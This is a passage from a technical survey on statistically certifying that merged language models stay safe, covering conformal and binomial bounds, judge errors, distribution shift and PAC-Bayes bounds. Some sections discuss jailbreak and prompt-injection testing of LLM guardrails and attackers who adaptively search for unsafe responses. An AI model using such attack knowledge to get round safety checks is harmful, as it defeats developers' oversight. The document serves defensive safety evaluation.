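*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) does make that assumption, in a strong form. It requires any prompt that gets a safe response at one coefficient to also get one at every coefficient nearer the safe end. The method then picks the coefficient farthest from the safe end at which the share of unsafe responses is at most $\alpha - (1-\alpha)/n$. In the example, this limit allows 14 unsafe responses instead of 8.

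The allowance is larger because the guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the guarantee as an average over both the calibration data and the next prompt. If many teams each calibrated a merge this way, at most 5% of their next responses would be unsafe on average, but any one team's merge could be worse. For a particular merge with 14 unsafe responses in 300, the binomial formula gives a limit of 7.2%. A developer deciding whether to release that merge needs the binomial limit.

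*Conformal Risk Control* proves that if the assumption fails, the average can exceed the target by an arbitrary amount. The paper restores the guarantee by counting a prompt as unsafe at a given coefficient if the response was unsafe there or at any safer setting. This can raise the failure count. In the example, the 11 failures at 0.4 would also count against 0.5 and everything beyond it. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) drops the assumption, but its guarantee loosens when adding or removing one data point would change the risk of the chosen setting.

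The method in *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) may be the nearest published analogue to choosing a merging coefficient. It interpolates between a safe model and one optimised for performance, and limits how much more probable a response may be under the optimised model than under the safe one. It sets this limit using data from the safe model and enforces it by generating responses and rejecting some. An aligned parent and a merged model could fill the two roles, but the developer would have to run both to compute the ratio of probabilities, so merging would no longer save memory. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, active learning and the design of biological molecules, but not on refusals.

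### Searches that adapt to the test prompts

The correction for 20 candidates works only if the team lists them before using the prompts. A search that uses the scores of the first five merges to choose the sixth has no such list. The union bound must then cover every merge the search could have reached, including those it never built.

Correcting for every merge in the grid still gives a useful limit when the grid is small. Five parents with ten possible coefficients each make 100,000 merges, and correcting for all of them gives a zero-failure limit of 4.7% on 300 prompts. This limit holds however the search chooses among those merges. For layer-wise AdaMerging, with 1,248 coefficients, ten values each would make $10^{1248}$ merges, and the limit would exceed 99.9%. PAC-Bayes bounds are another way to handle coefficients learned from the data.

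Another option is to restrict the test feedback the search receives. If it receives only "pass" or "fail" after each of 20 tests, and nothing else about the test prompts influences it, it can reach at most $2^{20}-1$ different merges, about a million. The zero-failure limit is then 5.5%. If it receives the exact number of unsafe responses each time, so many more sequences of results are possible that the limit rises to 31%.

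*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) implements this idea for a related problem. The guardrail is a general-purpose language model with a system prompt instructing it to block malicious inputs or outputs. The method searches for a system prompt that lets through as much harmless traffic as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a target. To adapt it to merging, candidate merges could replace the candidate system prompts, and the unsafe rate could replace the missed-attack rate.

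Their first procedure, CPS, generates 20 system prompts using only training data, then certifies them on separate data with the Clopper–Pearson bound and a Bonferroni correction. The second, CRISP, rewrites system prompts over several rounds in response to earlier certificates, and protects the certification data with a technique called Guess-and-Check. For each new system prompt, CRISP computes one upper limit from the training data and another from the protected data. If the training limit is higher, the search receives only that limit and confirmation that the check succeeded. Otherwise, the search receives a rounded version of the protected-data limit, and the failure counts toward a fixed maximum. The search stops when it reaches that maximum.

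CPS could not certify any system prompt in four of 12 prompt-injection settings, while CRISP certified one in all 12. Jawad and colleagues repeated one experiment on 50 random data splits, with a target of 20% and 90% confidence. CRISP certified a system prompt on 49 splits, and all 49 stayed below the target on held-out tests, so the bounds look conservative in practice.

The targets, though, were between 10% and 30%. The larger prompt-injection dataset had 903 attacks, enough to certify a miss rate of at most 0.6% for a system prompt that missed none, even after correcting for 20 candidates. The targets there were loose because of how many attacks the guardrails missed. The smaller dataset was more limiting because it had 149 attacks for certification, so CPS could certify a 10% target only for a system prompt that missed five or fewer.

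### What counts as a fresh prompt

All of these calculations assume that the test prompts had no influence on the model. This is hard to check for a merge, because any of its parents may have been trained on them. For instance, testing a merge of Choudhary and colleagues' refusing parent on the WildJailbreak examples used to train that parent would be weak evidence of how the merge handles unseen jailbreaks. Developers who download parents often have no access to the training data, so the safest course is to write or collect prompts after the parents' release.

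Test prompts can also leak into the merging step, with or without safety labels. If AdaMerging's unlabelled inputs include the safety prompts, the sample is no longer fresh, even if nobody looked at any unsafe responses.

Near-duplicate prompts break the independence assumption. Suppose a team writes 30 harmful requests and paraphrases each into ten versions. If the model treats all versions of a request alike, the 300 prompts carry only as much information as 30, and the true zero-failure limit is 9.5%.

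The choice of distribution matters just as much. A public benchmark is a fixed list, not a random sample of what users might send, so running all 400 HarmBench requests measures the model only on those requests. Logged traffic provides a real distribution, but most of it is harmless. If one logged request in a hundred is harmful, a model that complies with every harmful request still has an unsafe rate of 1%. Jawad and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring missed attacks among malicious inputs only, and a developer testing a merge should likewise sample from harmful requests.

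### When the judge makes mistakes

The test limits how often the judge labels a response unsafe, which differs from how often responses are unsafe. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the relation. If the judge flags a share $t$ of truly unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones, then

$$\text{flagged rate} = f + (t - f)\,U .$$

The flagged rate is always at least $tU$, so dividing its certified limit by $t$ gives a valid limit on $U$ even if $f$ is unknown. If a judge that misses 20% of unsafe responses flags none of 300, the limit rises from 0.99% to 1.24%. If the judge misses half, the limit is 2.0%.

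In practice the miss rate is also an estimate. Suppose people identify 100 unsafe responses and the judge catches 80 of them. To keep 95% confidence overall, the developer can allow each of the two estimates a 2.5% chance of error. The judge then catches at least 70.8% of unsafe responses, the flagged rate is at most 1.22%, and the true unsafe rate is at most 1.7%. This bound assumes that the judge performs as well on the merged model's responses as it did on those 100, which probably came from other models because a merge with a clean score has no known unsafe responses.

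False alarms cause more trouble when the target is low. With $t = 80\%$ and $f = 5\%$, a perfectly safe model has a flagged rate of 5%, and a model with a true unsafe rate of 1% has a flagged rate of 5.75%. To tell them apart, we need to know $f$ to within a fraction of a percentage point, which would require people to label more than 2,000 safe responses. It takes much less work to have people review the flagged responses, about 15 in a test of 300, and count only those they confirm. The correction for missed responses still applies.

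Feng and colleagues combine a small human-labelled set with a large judge-labelled one (100 and 10,000 examples in their main illustration, which tests for a failure rate of 25%). They describe their error control as valid for finite samples, but their theorem includes error terms that vanish only as the samples grow. They also warn that their normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare and suggest using exact Clopper–Pearson bounds instead, which are the better choice for a safety test with few or no failures.

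A certificate can also miss the judge's errors because it defines risk as the judge's own score. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies a decoding method that regenerates any passage its guardrail model scores as risky, and it defines risk as that same guardrail's score. The method therefore keeps responses that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe, and the certificate does not cover harms that the guardrail fails to recognise. A merge tuned against a safety classifier and then certified with it would have the same defect. The remedy is to certify the merge with a second judge that had no part in the tuning.

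### When users send different prompts

When users' requests drift from the distribution of the test prompts, the developer can sometimes calculate how much the limit must rise. If 2% of requests are of a new kind and the rest still follow the old distribution, then in the worst case every new request draws an unsafe response, and the unsafe rate is at most 98% of the old limit plus 2 percentage points. A limit of 1.0% would rise to about 3.0%.

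If the mix of requests changes but no new ones appear, the new unsafe rate is at most $w$ times the old limit, where $w$ is the largest factor by which any prompt has become more common. Tripling the frequency of some requests therefore also raises a 1.0% limit to at most 3.0%. Both calculations require a figure for how far the traffic has shifted, which the original test cannot provide.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested a method that withholds answers whose confidence score falls below a calibrated threshold. The tasks included question answering and extracting names from text. When Kotte applied the threshold to a different dataset, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. This was a severe test, more like a launch in a new market than a slow change in user habits, because the model's error rate on each new dataset was above the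 target before any answers were withheld. Under gradual change, a version that kept adjusting its threshold cut violations from 60% to 4%, but it needed feedback on live answers. The equivalent for a merged model is to keep sampling and judging real requests after release.

### Attackers who search for failures

If a certificate limits the rate of unsafe responses to 1%, someone who sends 100 random prompts from the tested distribution could get at least one unsafe response with probability as high as 63%. An attacker who learns from each reply can do better than random, and the certificate does not limit that attacker's success rate.

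Jawad and colleagues tested their guardrails this way on 30 malicious inputs. They made up to 100 altered versions of each and counted an attack as successful if any version got through. One system prompt, optimised for average accuracy, missed 80% of the attacks within 40 attempts. CRISP's most cautious system prompt missed no more than 7% (two of the 30) after 100. That is encouraging, but two failures in 30 support an upper limit of only about 20% on the miss rate, even for this one attack method. The same system prompt also blocked 42% of harmless inputs in the ordinary test, which probably accounts for some of its resistance.

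Developers can include known attacks in the test distribution. *Lumos* (2025) reports certificates for ten prompts, each combined with 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks. For Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, the certified lower bound on the probability of a safe response ranged from 54% to 79% on seven prompts. On the other three, the certified probability was at most 21%. An average over all ten would hide those three, which an attacker would use. Certificates of this kind also apply only to jailbreaks that the sampler can produce, so they don't cover new kinds of attack.

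Searching for failures can still prove that a merge is unsafe on a given prompt. Nazeri and colleagues steer a model towards harmful continuations of a fixed prompt, then add up the exact probabilities that the model, without steering, assigns to the ones they find. If the judge's labels are correct, the sum is a guaranteed lower limit on the probability of harm. If the search finds nothing, the limit is zero, which is compatible with any unsafe rate.

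## Bounding the difference between a merged model and its aligned parent

A developer who already trusts the aligned parent mainly wants to know what the merge changed. Bounding each model's unsafe rate separately gives a loose limit on that change. Suppose that on the same 1,000 prompts the judge labels 50 of the parent's responses unsafe and 48 of the merged model's. If each binomial limit has a 2.5% chance of error, the parent's unsafe rate is at least 3.7% and the merged model's is at most 6.3%. The developer can certify only that the rate rose by no more than 2.6 percentage points. Comparing the models prompt by prompt can lower that limit to 0.9 points using the same 2,000 responses.

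### Only regressions can raise the unsafe rate

Call a prompt a *regression* if the parent's response is safe and the merged model's is unsafe, and an *improvement* if it is the other way round. Let $r$ and $s$ be the probabilities of a regression and an improvement. Prompts on which both responses are unsafe add equally to both models' unsafe rates, so they cancel:

$$\Delta_D = r - s .$$

Since neither probability can be negative,

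$$\Delta_D \le r \le r + s \qquad\text{and}\qquad |\Delta_D| \le r + s .$$

The *disagreement*, $r+s$, is the probability that the two verdicts differ. The unsafe rates therefore differ by at most the disagreement, and only regressions can raise the merged model's rate above the parent's.

In the example, suppose the verdicts differ on 12 of the 1,000 prompts, with 5 regressions and 7 improvements. By the binomial formula, the disagreement rate is at most 1.9% with 95% confidence, so the unsafe rate changed by at most 1.9 points in either direction. The same formula applied to the 5 regressions alone limits the rise to about 1.05 points. A developer can also subtract the improvements by allowing a 2.5% chance of error in the bound for each count. The regression rate $r$ is then at most 1.16% and the improvement rate $s$ is at least 0.28%, so the rise is at most 0.9 points.

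The conditions for testing a finished merge now apply to both models, and the same judge must label both sets of responses.

Counting regressions is an established way to check software updates. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) calls them "negative flips", meaning inputs that a classifier got right before an update and wrong after it. The paper reduces them by taking a weighted average of the old and new models' weights, which is itself a merge. Giving the old model a larger share reduces negative flips but eventually lowers accuracy. In all but one experiment, some mixture matched the new model's accuracy with significantly fewer negative flips. The experiments used classifiers, so they don't show that averaging preserves refusals.

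### Certificates from disagreement

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, presented at the UAI conference in August, built a general certificate on the disagreement inequality. Take two classifiers $f$ and $h$ with error rates $R(f)$ and $R(h)$, and suppose their predictions differ on $k$ of $m$ fresh inputs. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(f) \le R(h) + B(k, m, \delta),$$

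where $B$ is the binomial upper limit. The inputs don't need correct labels, because whenever both classifiers predict the same class, they are both right or both wrong. The price is that the method cannot tell which classifier is right when they differ, so every difference counts against $f$.

The paper mainly uses this result to certify a network $f$ that has no usable bound of its own. The bound for $f$ is the bound for a *surrogate* $h$, a second trained model for which theory gives a tight bound, plus the disagreement between the two models. The simplest surrogate has the same architecture as $f$ but is trained on a random part of the training data, so the rest can serve as its test set. Other surrogates use PAC-Bayes bounds or bounds for models that compress into very few bits. The table gives results for two image-recognition datasets, in per cent. The bounds hold with 99% confidence.

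| | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR10 (small photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured test error of the network | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| Bound, random-subset surrogate | 1.8 | 17.4 |
| Bound, compressed surrogate | 3.5 | 35.1 |
| Bound, PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.8 | 28.1 |
| Earlier bound based on partitioning the inputs | 86.6 | 90.6 |

Random guessing is wrong 90% of the time on these datasets, so the earlier bound guarantees almost nothing. A bound based on the size of the network's weights exceeded $10^{21}$% on CIFAR10.

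The disagreement certificates are a large advance on those, but the CIFAR10 figures show how much looser they are for ignoring which model is right when the two disagree. The compressed surrogate had a test error of 15.0% and a certified limit of 20.2%. Adding the disagreement raised the limit by 15 points, even though the network was 9 points more accurate than its surrogate. Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 9,000 CIFAR10 images to measure disagreement and ignored their labels. If the network were tested directly on that many labelled images, an error of 5.8% would certify a limit of about 6.4%, so the surrogate is useful only when labels are hard to get.

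Another experiment, closer to merging, compares a model with its replacement and doesn't need a separate bound for either. The original models were DistilBERT and GPT2, two language models trained to sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative. Their replacements were *quantised* versions, which store each weight in fewer bits. For one 4-bit version of each model, the certificate limited the change in error rate to about 2 points. Compressing weights to 2 bits greatly reduced performance.

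The 2-point limit is based on roughly 2.8 million held-out reviews, so almost all of it is real disagreement rather than an allowance for sampling error. With the same observed disagreement on 1,000 reviews, the limit would be 3.3 points.

### What a merge would require

Bazinet and colleagues do not study merging, and they mention text generation only as a possible extension. Applying their theorem to a merge is therefore an inference, though a short one. A model and a judge can together be treated as a classifier that maps each prompt to "safe" or "unsafe". If "safe" is the correct answer for every prompt, the classifier's error rate is the model's unsafe rate. With the aligned parent as $h$ and the merged model as $f$, the certificate limits how much alignment degrades.

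The developer needs fresh prompts, access to the aligned parent during the test, and a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same response. Responses must also be deterministic, or the disagreement will include sampling randomness. The parent isn't needed after release, so the merge keeps its memory savings.

However, unlabelled data loses most of its appeal when a judge is needed to tell whether two verdicts differ. The judge's verdicts also show which response was unsafe, so the developer can count regressions instead and get the tighter limit. Unlabelled data remains useful when the merged model is itself a classifier, such as a guardrail that sorts prompts into harmful and harmless. The developer can then compare its decisions with the parent's on logged traffic without labelling the prompts.

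A merge will probably disagree with its parent more than a quantised model does, because quantisation is meant to preserve the model's behaviour and merging is meant to change it. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, adding a mathematics skill to Qwen2.5-7B lowered its unsafe rate by 9.5 percentage points. The safety verdicts on the merged model and its parent must therefore have differed on at least 9.5% of the prompts, so a bound based on disagreement alone would have allowed the unsafe rate to rise by at least 9.5 points, even though it fell.

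People who check the judge's work can start with the few prompts where its verdicts on the two responses differ, but any regressions it missed are among the prompts where it passed both.

### Sampled responses disagree even without a merge

Chat models usually sample their responses at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. If its probability of an unsafe response to a given prompt is $p$, two independent samples get different verdicts with probability

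$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

This is zero when the model always refuses or always complies, and reaches 50% at $p = 0.5$. Half of it looks like regression and half like improvement.

Suppose the merged model is an exact copy of its parent, and every prompt has a 20% chance of drawing an unsafe response. On 1,000 prompts, the developer would still see about 160 regressions and 160 improvements. The table shows the resulting 95% confidence limits on the rise in the unsafe rate, in percentage points, next to those from the earlier example.

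| What the limit uses | 5 regressions, 7 improvements | Identical models, 160 of each |
|---|---|---|
| All differences | 1.9 | 34.5 |
| Regressions only | 1.05 | 18.0 |
| Regressions minus improvements | 0.9 | 4.6 |

More prompts help only in the last row, where the limit falls to about 1.4 points with 10,000 prompts. Even with that many, the limit from regressions alone stays above 16 points, because 16% of prompts produce a safe response followed by an unsafe one. A model that always failed on the same 20% of prompts would have the same unsafe rate but would never disagree with its copy.

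Real chat models fall between these extremes. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four chat models, with five runs at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, the label changed at least once in five runs on 23.6% of prompts. On average, 92.6% of the runs on a prompt shared its most common label. These figures imply that any two runs of the unchanged model disagreed on 12% to 14% of prompts. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token, they disagreed on a little under 3%. Both disagreement rates would be lower with only two labels.

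Some disagreement remains at temperature 0 because hardware rounding varies and the judge is inconsistent. For Qwen 2.5 7B, labels changed on 81 prompts, and Larsen traced at least 9 of these to the judge alone. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, independently each time, will give two perfectly safe models different verdicts on 9.5% of prompts.

The instability was concentrated in certain topics. In an analysis of Llama, Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 80% of its 20 runs had the same label. By that standard, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking. Ma and colleagues also had trouble scoring copyright requests. A developer who scores copyright requests separately could expect a tighter limit on the remaining prompts.

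Testing at temperature 0 removes most of the noise, but the certificate then covers only temperature 0. Giving both models the same random numbers also reduces noise. Two identical models would then produce identical text. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses this method on several benchmarks and finds that it takes up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. The method leaves each model's distribution of responses unchanged, so the equation $\Delta_D = r - s$ still holds and a certificate based on it remains valid. For a merge, the benefit probably shrinks once the two responses diverge, because the models are then continuing different texts.

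### A small average can hide severe regressions

Alignment degradation is an average over prompts, so it can be zero even if the merged model does worse on many prompts, provided that it does better on as many others. A limit on the overall share of prompts that regress doesn't prevent the regressions from being concentrated in one topic. If at most 1.05% of all prompts regressed and one topic makes up 5% of the prompts, responses to up to 21% of the prompts on that topic could have become unsafe.

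The problem is more serious when a bound limits an average score. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, analyse it for fine-tuning, not for merging. They take a prompt $x$ with a desired safe reply $\tilde y$ and measure how much less likely that reply has become:

$$\Delta\ell(x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{new}}(\tilde y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ the model after it. A value of 1 means the safe reply is about 2.7 times less likely than before, and a value of 4.6 means it is 100 times less likely.

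Many methods for preserving safety limit the average of $\Delta\ell$ over a set of safety prompts. Let $\mu$ be this limit, $\tau > \mu$ an unacceptable level of degradation, and $\alpha$ any share of prompts with $\alpha\tau < \mu$. The paper's proposition shows that some non-negative pattern of degradation averages at most $\mu$ but exceeds $\tau$ on a share $\alpha$ of the prompts. The proof sets degradation slightly above $\tau$ on that share and to zero on the rest.

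If degradation is never negative, Markov's inequality, used earlier to bound the unsafe rate, limits the share of prompts whose degradation reaches $\tau$ to at most $\mu/\tau$, where $\mu$ is the average degradation. With an average of 0.05, at most 5% of prompts can reach a degradation of 1, and at most 1.1% can reach 4.6. The same average could mean that every safe reply is about 5% less likely, which few users would notice, or that the safe reply is about 150 times less likely on one prompt in a hundred and unchanged on the rest.

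The commonly used average is weaker still, because it includes gains as negative degradation, so Markov's inequality no longer applies. If $\Delta\ell$ is −0.5 on 90% of prompts and 4.5 on the other 10%, the average is zero even though the safe reply has become 90 times less likely on that 10%.

Entesari and Fazlyab replace the average with a *chance constraint*, which limits how often the degradation may exceed a threshold:

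$$\Pr\big[\Delta\ell(x) > \tau\big] \le \alpha .$$

In their experiments, $\tau$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 5%. A count of violations has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a larger quantity that has one. At each training step, they change the update just enough to keep this quantity within its limit.

With their settings, the substitute simplifies to ten times the average of $\max(\Delta\ell, 0)$, and the constraint requires that average to be at most 0.005. The method therefore limits an average, but it avoids the two problems with such limits because gains cannot offset losses and the limit is tight enough for Markov's inequality to guarantee the 5%.

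The team first trained each of three chat models on 5,000 safe replies to make an aligned reference. They then fine-tuned each reference on 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half harmful requests with harmful answers. The table covers the runs in which the ordinary task was school mathematics (GSM8K). It shows the percentage of 700 held-out harmful prompts for which a classifier flagged the response as harmful.

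| Model | Original chat model | Aligned reference | Plain fine-tuning | With chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0 | 35.0 | 63.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4 | 54.6 | 68.1 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3 | 78.6 | 89.4 | 79.4 |

The constraint kept the harmful rate within about a point of the reference on all three models. But with the constraint, the smallest model solved only 26.7% of the mathematics problems, compared with 63.3% after plain fine-tuning and 17.0% before any fine-tuning. When the task was sentiment classification instead, the same model lost less than two points of accuracy, and its harmful rate stayed between 31% and 34% as the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 50%.

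On two of the three models, though, the "aligned" reference was more harmful than the original chat model. Llama's degradation was less than one point, yet it gave harmful responses to 79% of the prompts. Any bound on a difference can be small even when both models are unsafe, so a developer should also measure the parent's unsafe rate.

The results also don't show how many individual prompts got worse. Harmful rates of 35.0% and 36.0% on the smallest model are compatible with regressions on as few as 1% of the prompts or as many as 36%, and only a paired count could distinguish these cases. On Qwen-3.5-9B, the harmful rate seems to miss some damage. It hardly changed, but the classifier's harm probability at the 90th percentile of prompts rose from 0.78 for the reference to 0.86 with the constraint.

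Satisfying the constraint in training does not certify the model, because the constraint applies to the safety examples used in training, and Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that estimating it from small batches can let violations through. But their measure of degradation could support a certificate for a merge if a developer computed $\Delta\ell$ between the aligned parent and the merged model on fresh prompts with known safe replies. If $\Delta\ell$ exceeded the chosen threshold on 10 of 1,000 prompts, the binomial formula would put the true share of such prompts at no more than 1.7%. This test avoids the noise of sampled responses because the models only score existing replies.

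The bound would certify the probability of only one particular wording, so a merged model that refuses just as firmly in different words would appear to have degraded. The more dangerous error is missing a real loss of alignment. Any specific long reply is very unlikely to begin with, so its probability can stay the same while the model's other responses turn from refusals into compliance. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest scoring the model's own responses instead, which would bring back the sampling noise.

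## PAC-Bayes certificates for learned merging weights

A developer who learns the merging weights from a set of judged responses can't also use those responses as a fresh test. Splitting the set avoids this but leaves fewer responses for learning and for testing. PAC-Bayes bounds let the developer use every response for both, but add a penalty that grows as the merging weights move away from their starting point. Kim and colleagues (UAI, August 2026) found that this penalty can be small enough to give non-vacuous certificates from 100 labelled examples. They certified errors on image and text tasks.

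### The two bounds

Let $P$ be the prior and $Q$ the posterior, both distributions over merging weights. Write $\hat L(Q)$ for the average error, on the $n$ examples in the sample, of merges drawn from $Q$. Write $L(Q)$ for their average error on new examples from the same distribution. The simpler bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$L(Q) \le \hat L(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}} .$$

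The second bound, from Langford and Seeger, has the same ingredients but compares the two error rates differently:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(n/\delta)}{n-1},
\qquad
\mathrm{kl}(a\|b) = (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b} + a\ln\frac{a}{b} .$$

The function $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)$ grows as an observed error rate $a$ becomes harder to reconcile with a true rate $b$. The certificate is the largest $L(Q)$ that satisfies the inequality, found by numerical search. This bound is never looser than the first and is much tighter when the observed error is close to zero. With 100 examples, no errors, a KL divergence of zero and $\delta = 0.05$, the first bound gives 19.6% and the second 7.4%.

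Both bounds hold for every posterior simultaneously, so a developer can try any number of posteriors, look at the results and keep the best one without listing the candidates beforehand.

The term $\ln(n/\delta)$ does not depend on how far the merging weights move during learning. With 100 examples it is 7.6, so even if the weights never move, the simpler bound adds $\sqrt{7.6/198} \approx 0.196$, or about 20 percentage points, to the error rate. This addition falls to 7 points with 1,000 examples and to 3.8 points with 4,000.

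The rest of the penalty is the KL divergence. Kim and colleagues use bell curves (Gaussians) for both distributions and give every merging weight the same variance $\sigma^2$ in each. The KL divergence then depends only on the distance between the two centres:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{\|\mu_Q - \mu_P\|^2}{2\sigma^2} .$$

With their variance of 0.05, this is ten times the squared distance. The variance also determines how much the sampled merges differ. With seven parents, each weight has a prior mean of 1/7, or 0.14, and a standard deviation of 0.22. A smaller variance would make the sampled merges more alike but increase the penalty for the same distance.

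### Why network size drops out

The parent models are fixed before the developer draws the sample, so the sample can influence the merged model only through the merging weights. The bound therefore needs to penalize only changes in those weights, regardless of the network's size.

The argument fails if any parent model was trained on the certification sample. To avoid this in their image experiments, Kim and colleagues leave out the parent fine-tuned on the target dataset and merge the other seven.

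Earlier certificates had to include a complexity penalty for the network's own weights. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained networks with millions of weights to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound, and obtained non-vacuous bounds from tens of thousands of examples. Perez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*, learned the prior from part of the data. On CIFAR-10, they certified an error rate of at most 18% for a randomised network with about 13 million weights, whose test error was 14.6%.

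Non-vacuous bounds for language models required extreme compression. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues confined the changes made in training to a small random subspace, so that a short file could describe the trained model. Shorter descriptions get a higher prior probability, which lowers the penalty in the bound. LoRA, a common way of training only a small set of added weights, gave vacuous bounds on next-word errors when used alone. The 2023 bounds treat each document as one example, while a follow-up, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), treats each token (a word or part of a word) as one. Both sets of bounds cover how well a model predicts text and don't cover refusals.

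### What 100 examples certified on satellite images

The image experiments used CLIP-ViT-B/32, a vision model with about 88 million weights. The table gives Kim and colleagues' results for EuroSAT, in per cent except for the columns on merging weights and KL divergence. The last column is calculated from their figures, as explained below.

| Method | Weights learned | Test error | Error on training examples | Certified error | Implied KL |
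|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no merging | 0 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 78.2 | 0.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 1 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 70.4 | 0.8 |
| TIES | 1 | 49.6 | 56.8 | 75.6 | 0.8 |
| Task-wise AdaMerging | 7 | 34.6 | 41.0 | 64.9 | 4.1 |
| Layer-wise AdaMerging | 196 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 100 (vacuous) | 855 |
| Layer-wise, bound optimised | 196 | 47.1 | 52.8 | 74.4 | 3.1 |
| Layer-wise, bound optimised, data-dependent prior | 196 | 33.3 | 21.2 | 48.3 | 0.8 |

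Most of the gap between measured and certified error for task arithmetic is the fixed charge for having only 100 examples. The paper also reports the simpler bound for each merge, which makes it possible to work backwards to the KL divergence. For task arithmetic, that bound is 71.4%, or 20.6 points above the training error, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = 198 \times 0.206^2 - 7.6 \approx 0.8 .$$

For layer-wise AdaMerging, the gap is 208.7 points and the same calculation gives 855. Its weights had each moved by about 0.66 (root mean square). This experiment has seven parents and 28 layers, so there are 196 weights, far fewer than the 1,248 in the original AdaMerging experiments.

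The base model's KL divergence should be zero because no weights moved, but the calculation gives 0.7. The discrepancy disappears if the tables used $\delta = 0.025$ instead of the stated 0.05. Task arithmetic's KL divergence would then be about 0.1, while the layer-wise figure would hardly change. Another table in the paper gives different test errors for task arithmetic. They resemble the errors given here for task-wise AdaMerging, so one of the labels may be wrong.

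*Bound optimisation* gave the layer-wise merge a non-vacuous certificate. It minimises the training error plus the penalty, rather than the training error alone. The count of errors has no useful gradient, so Kim and colleagues use an evolutionary search, which proposes a batch of merging weights, computes the bound for each, and concentrates the next batch around the better ones. The implied KL divergence fell from 855 to 3.1, which means the 196 weights moved by only about 0.04 on average. The certificate improved because the search left the merge close to where it started, but the test error rose from 29.2% to 47.1%. Task arithmetic, with only one weight, had a slightly better certificate and a slightly lower test error.

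A *data-dependent prior* avoids much of this loss. The developer splits the sample, learns merging weights from the first half, and centres the prior on them. The developer then uses the second half to learn further and to compute the bound, which is valid because the prior doesn't depend on that half. On EuroSAT, this approach gave a certificate of 48.3%, the lowest of any method, with a test error of 33.3%.

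The technique gave the best certificate on only two of the five image datasets in the paper's main results, EuroSAT and MNIST. On MNIST, the certificate was 30.9% and the test error was 11.7%. The layer-wise certificate got worse on GTSRB (traffic signs), rising from 81.9% to 86.1%, and on DTD (textures), rising from 66.3% to 75.5%. Halving the sample raises the fixed term in the bound to about 27 points, and a better prior has to offset that increase.

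Certificates from 100 examples also depend heavily on which examples are drawn. Kim and colleagues tried four variances for the bound-optimised layer-wise merge. On RESISC45, a set of aerial photographs, the test error stayed between 40.4% and 42.2%, but the certificate ranged from 59.3% to 69.6%. The certificate followed the training error, which was 49.0% at one setting and about 39% to 40% at the others. A different draw of 100 examples would explain such a jump better than a change in variance.

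### Certifying one fixed merge

The Gaussian certificates cover a predictor that draws new merging weights for every input. Its training error can only be estimated, because nobody can average over every possible draw. Kim and colleagues used ten draws and put the resulting estimate into the formula. At a 2.5% chance of error, a correction that assumes nothing about how much the draws vary could add as much as 43 points with ten draws, but only 1.4 points with 10,000. Their estimates are probably off by far less than 43 points, but a strict certificate would need the extra draws.

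If the developer lists $M$ merges in advance, the certificate can apply to a single chosen merge, without random draws. Each merge gets the same prior probability, and the posterior puts all its probability on the chosen one. The KL divergence is then $\ln M$, which is 3.0 for 20 merges and 11.5 for 100,000. Kim and colleagues include this version but present its results only in charts.

Rezk, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Model Diffusion for Certifiable Few-shot Transfer Learning*, built a method around the same idea. They train a generator on small add-on modules from earlier tasks, sample a large set of new modules from it, and pick the one with the lowest error on a few examples of the new task. For losses between 0 and 1, their bound is

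$$L(\theta) \le \hat L(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

A developer could generate a list of merges in the same way before looking at any safety prompts. But this bound combines the union bound used earlier for testing several merges with a looser limit for each candidate. If the best of 20 merges made no errors on 100 examples, the bound would give a maximum error rate of 17.3%, compared with 5.8% from the binomial limit with the same correction.

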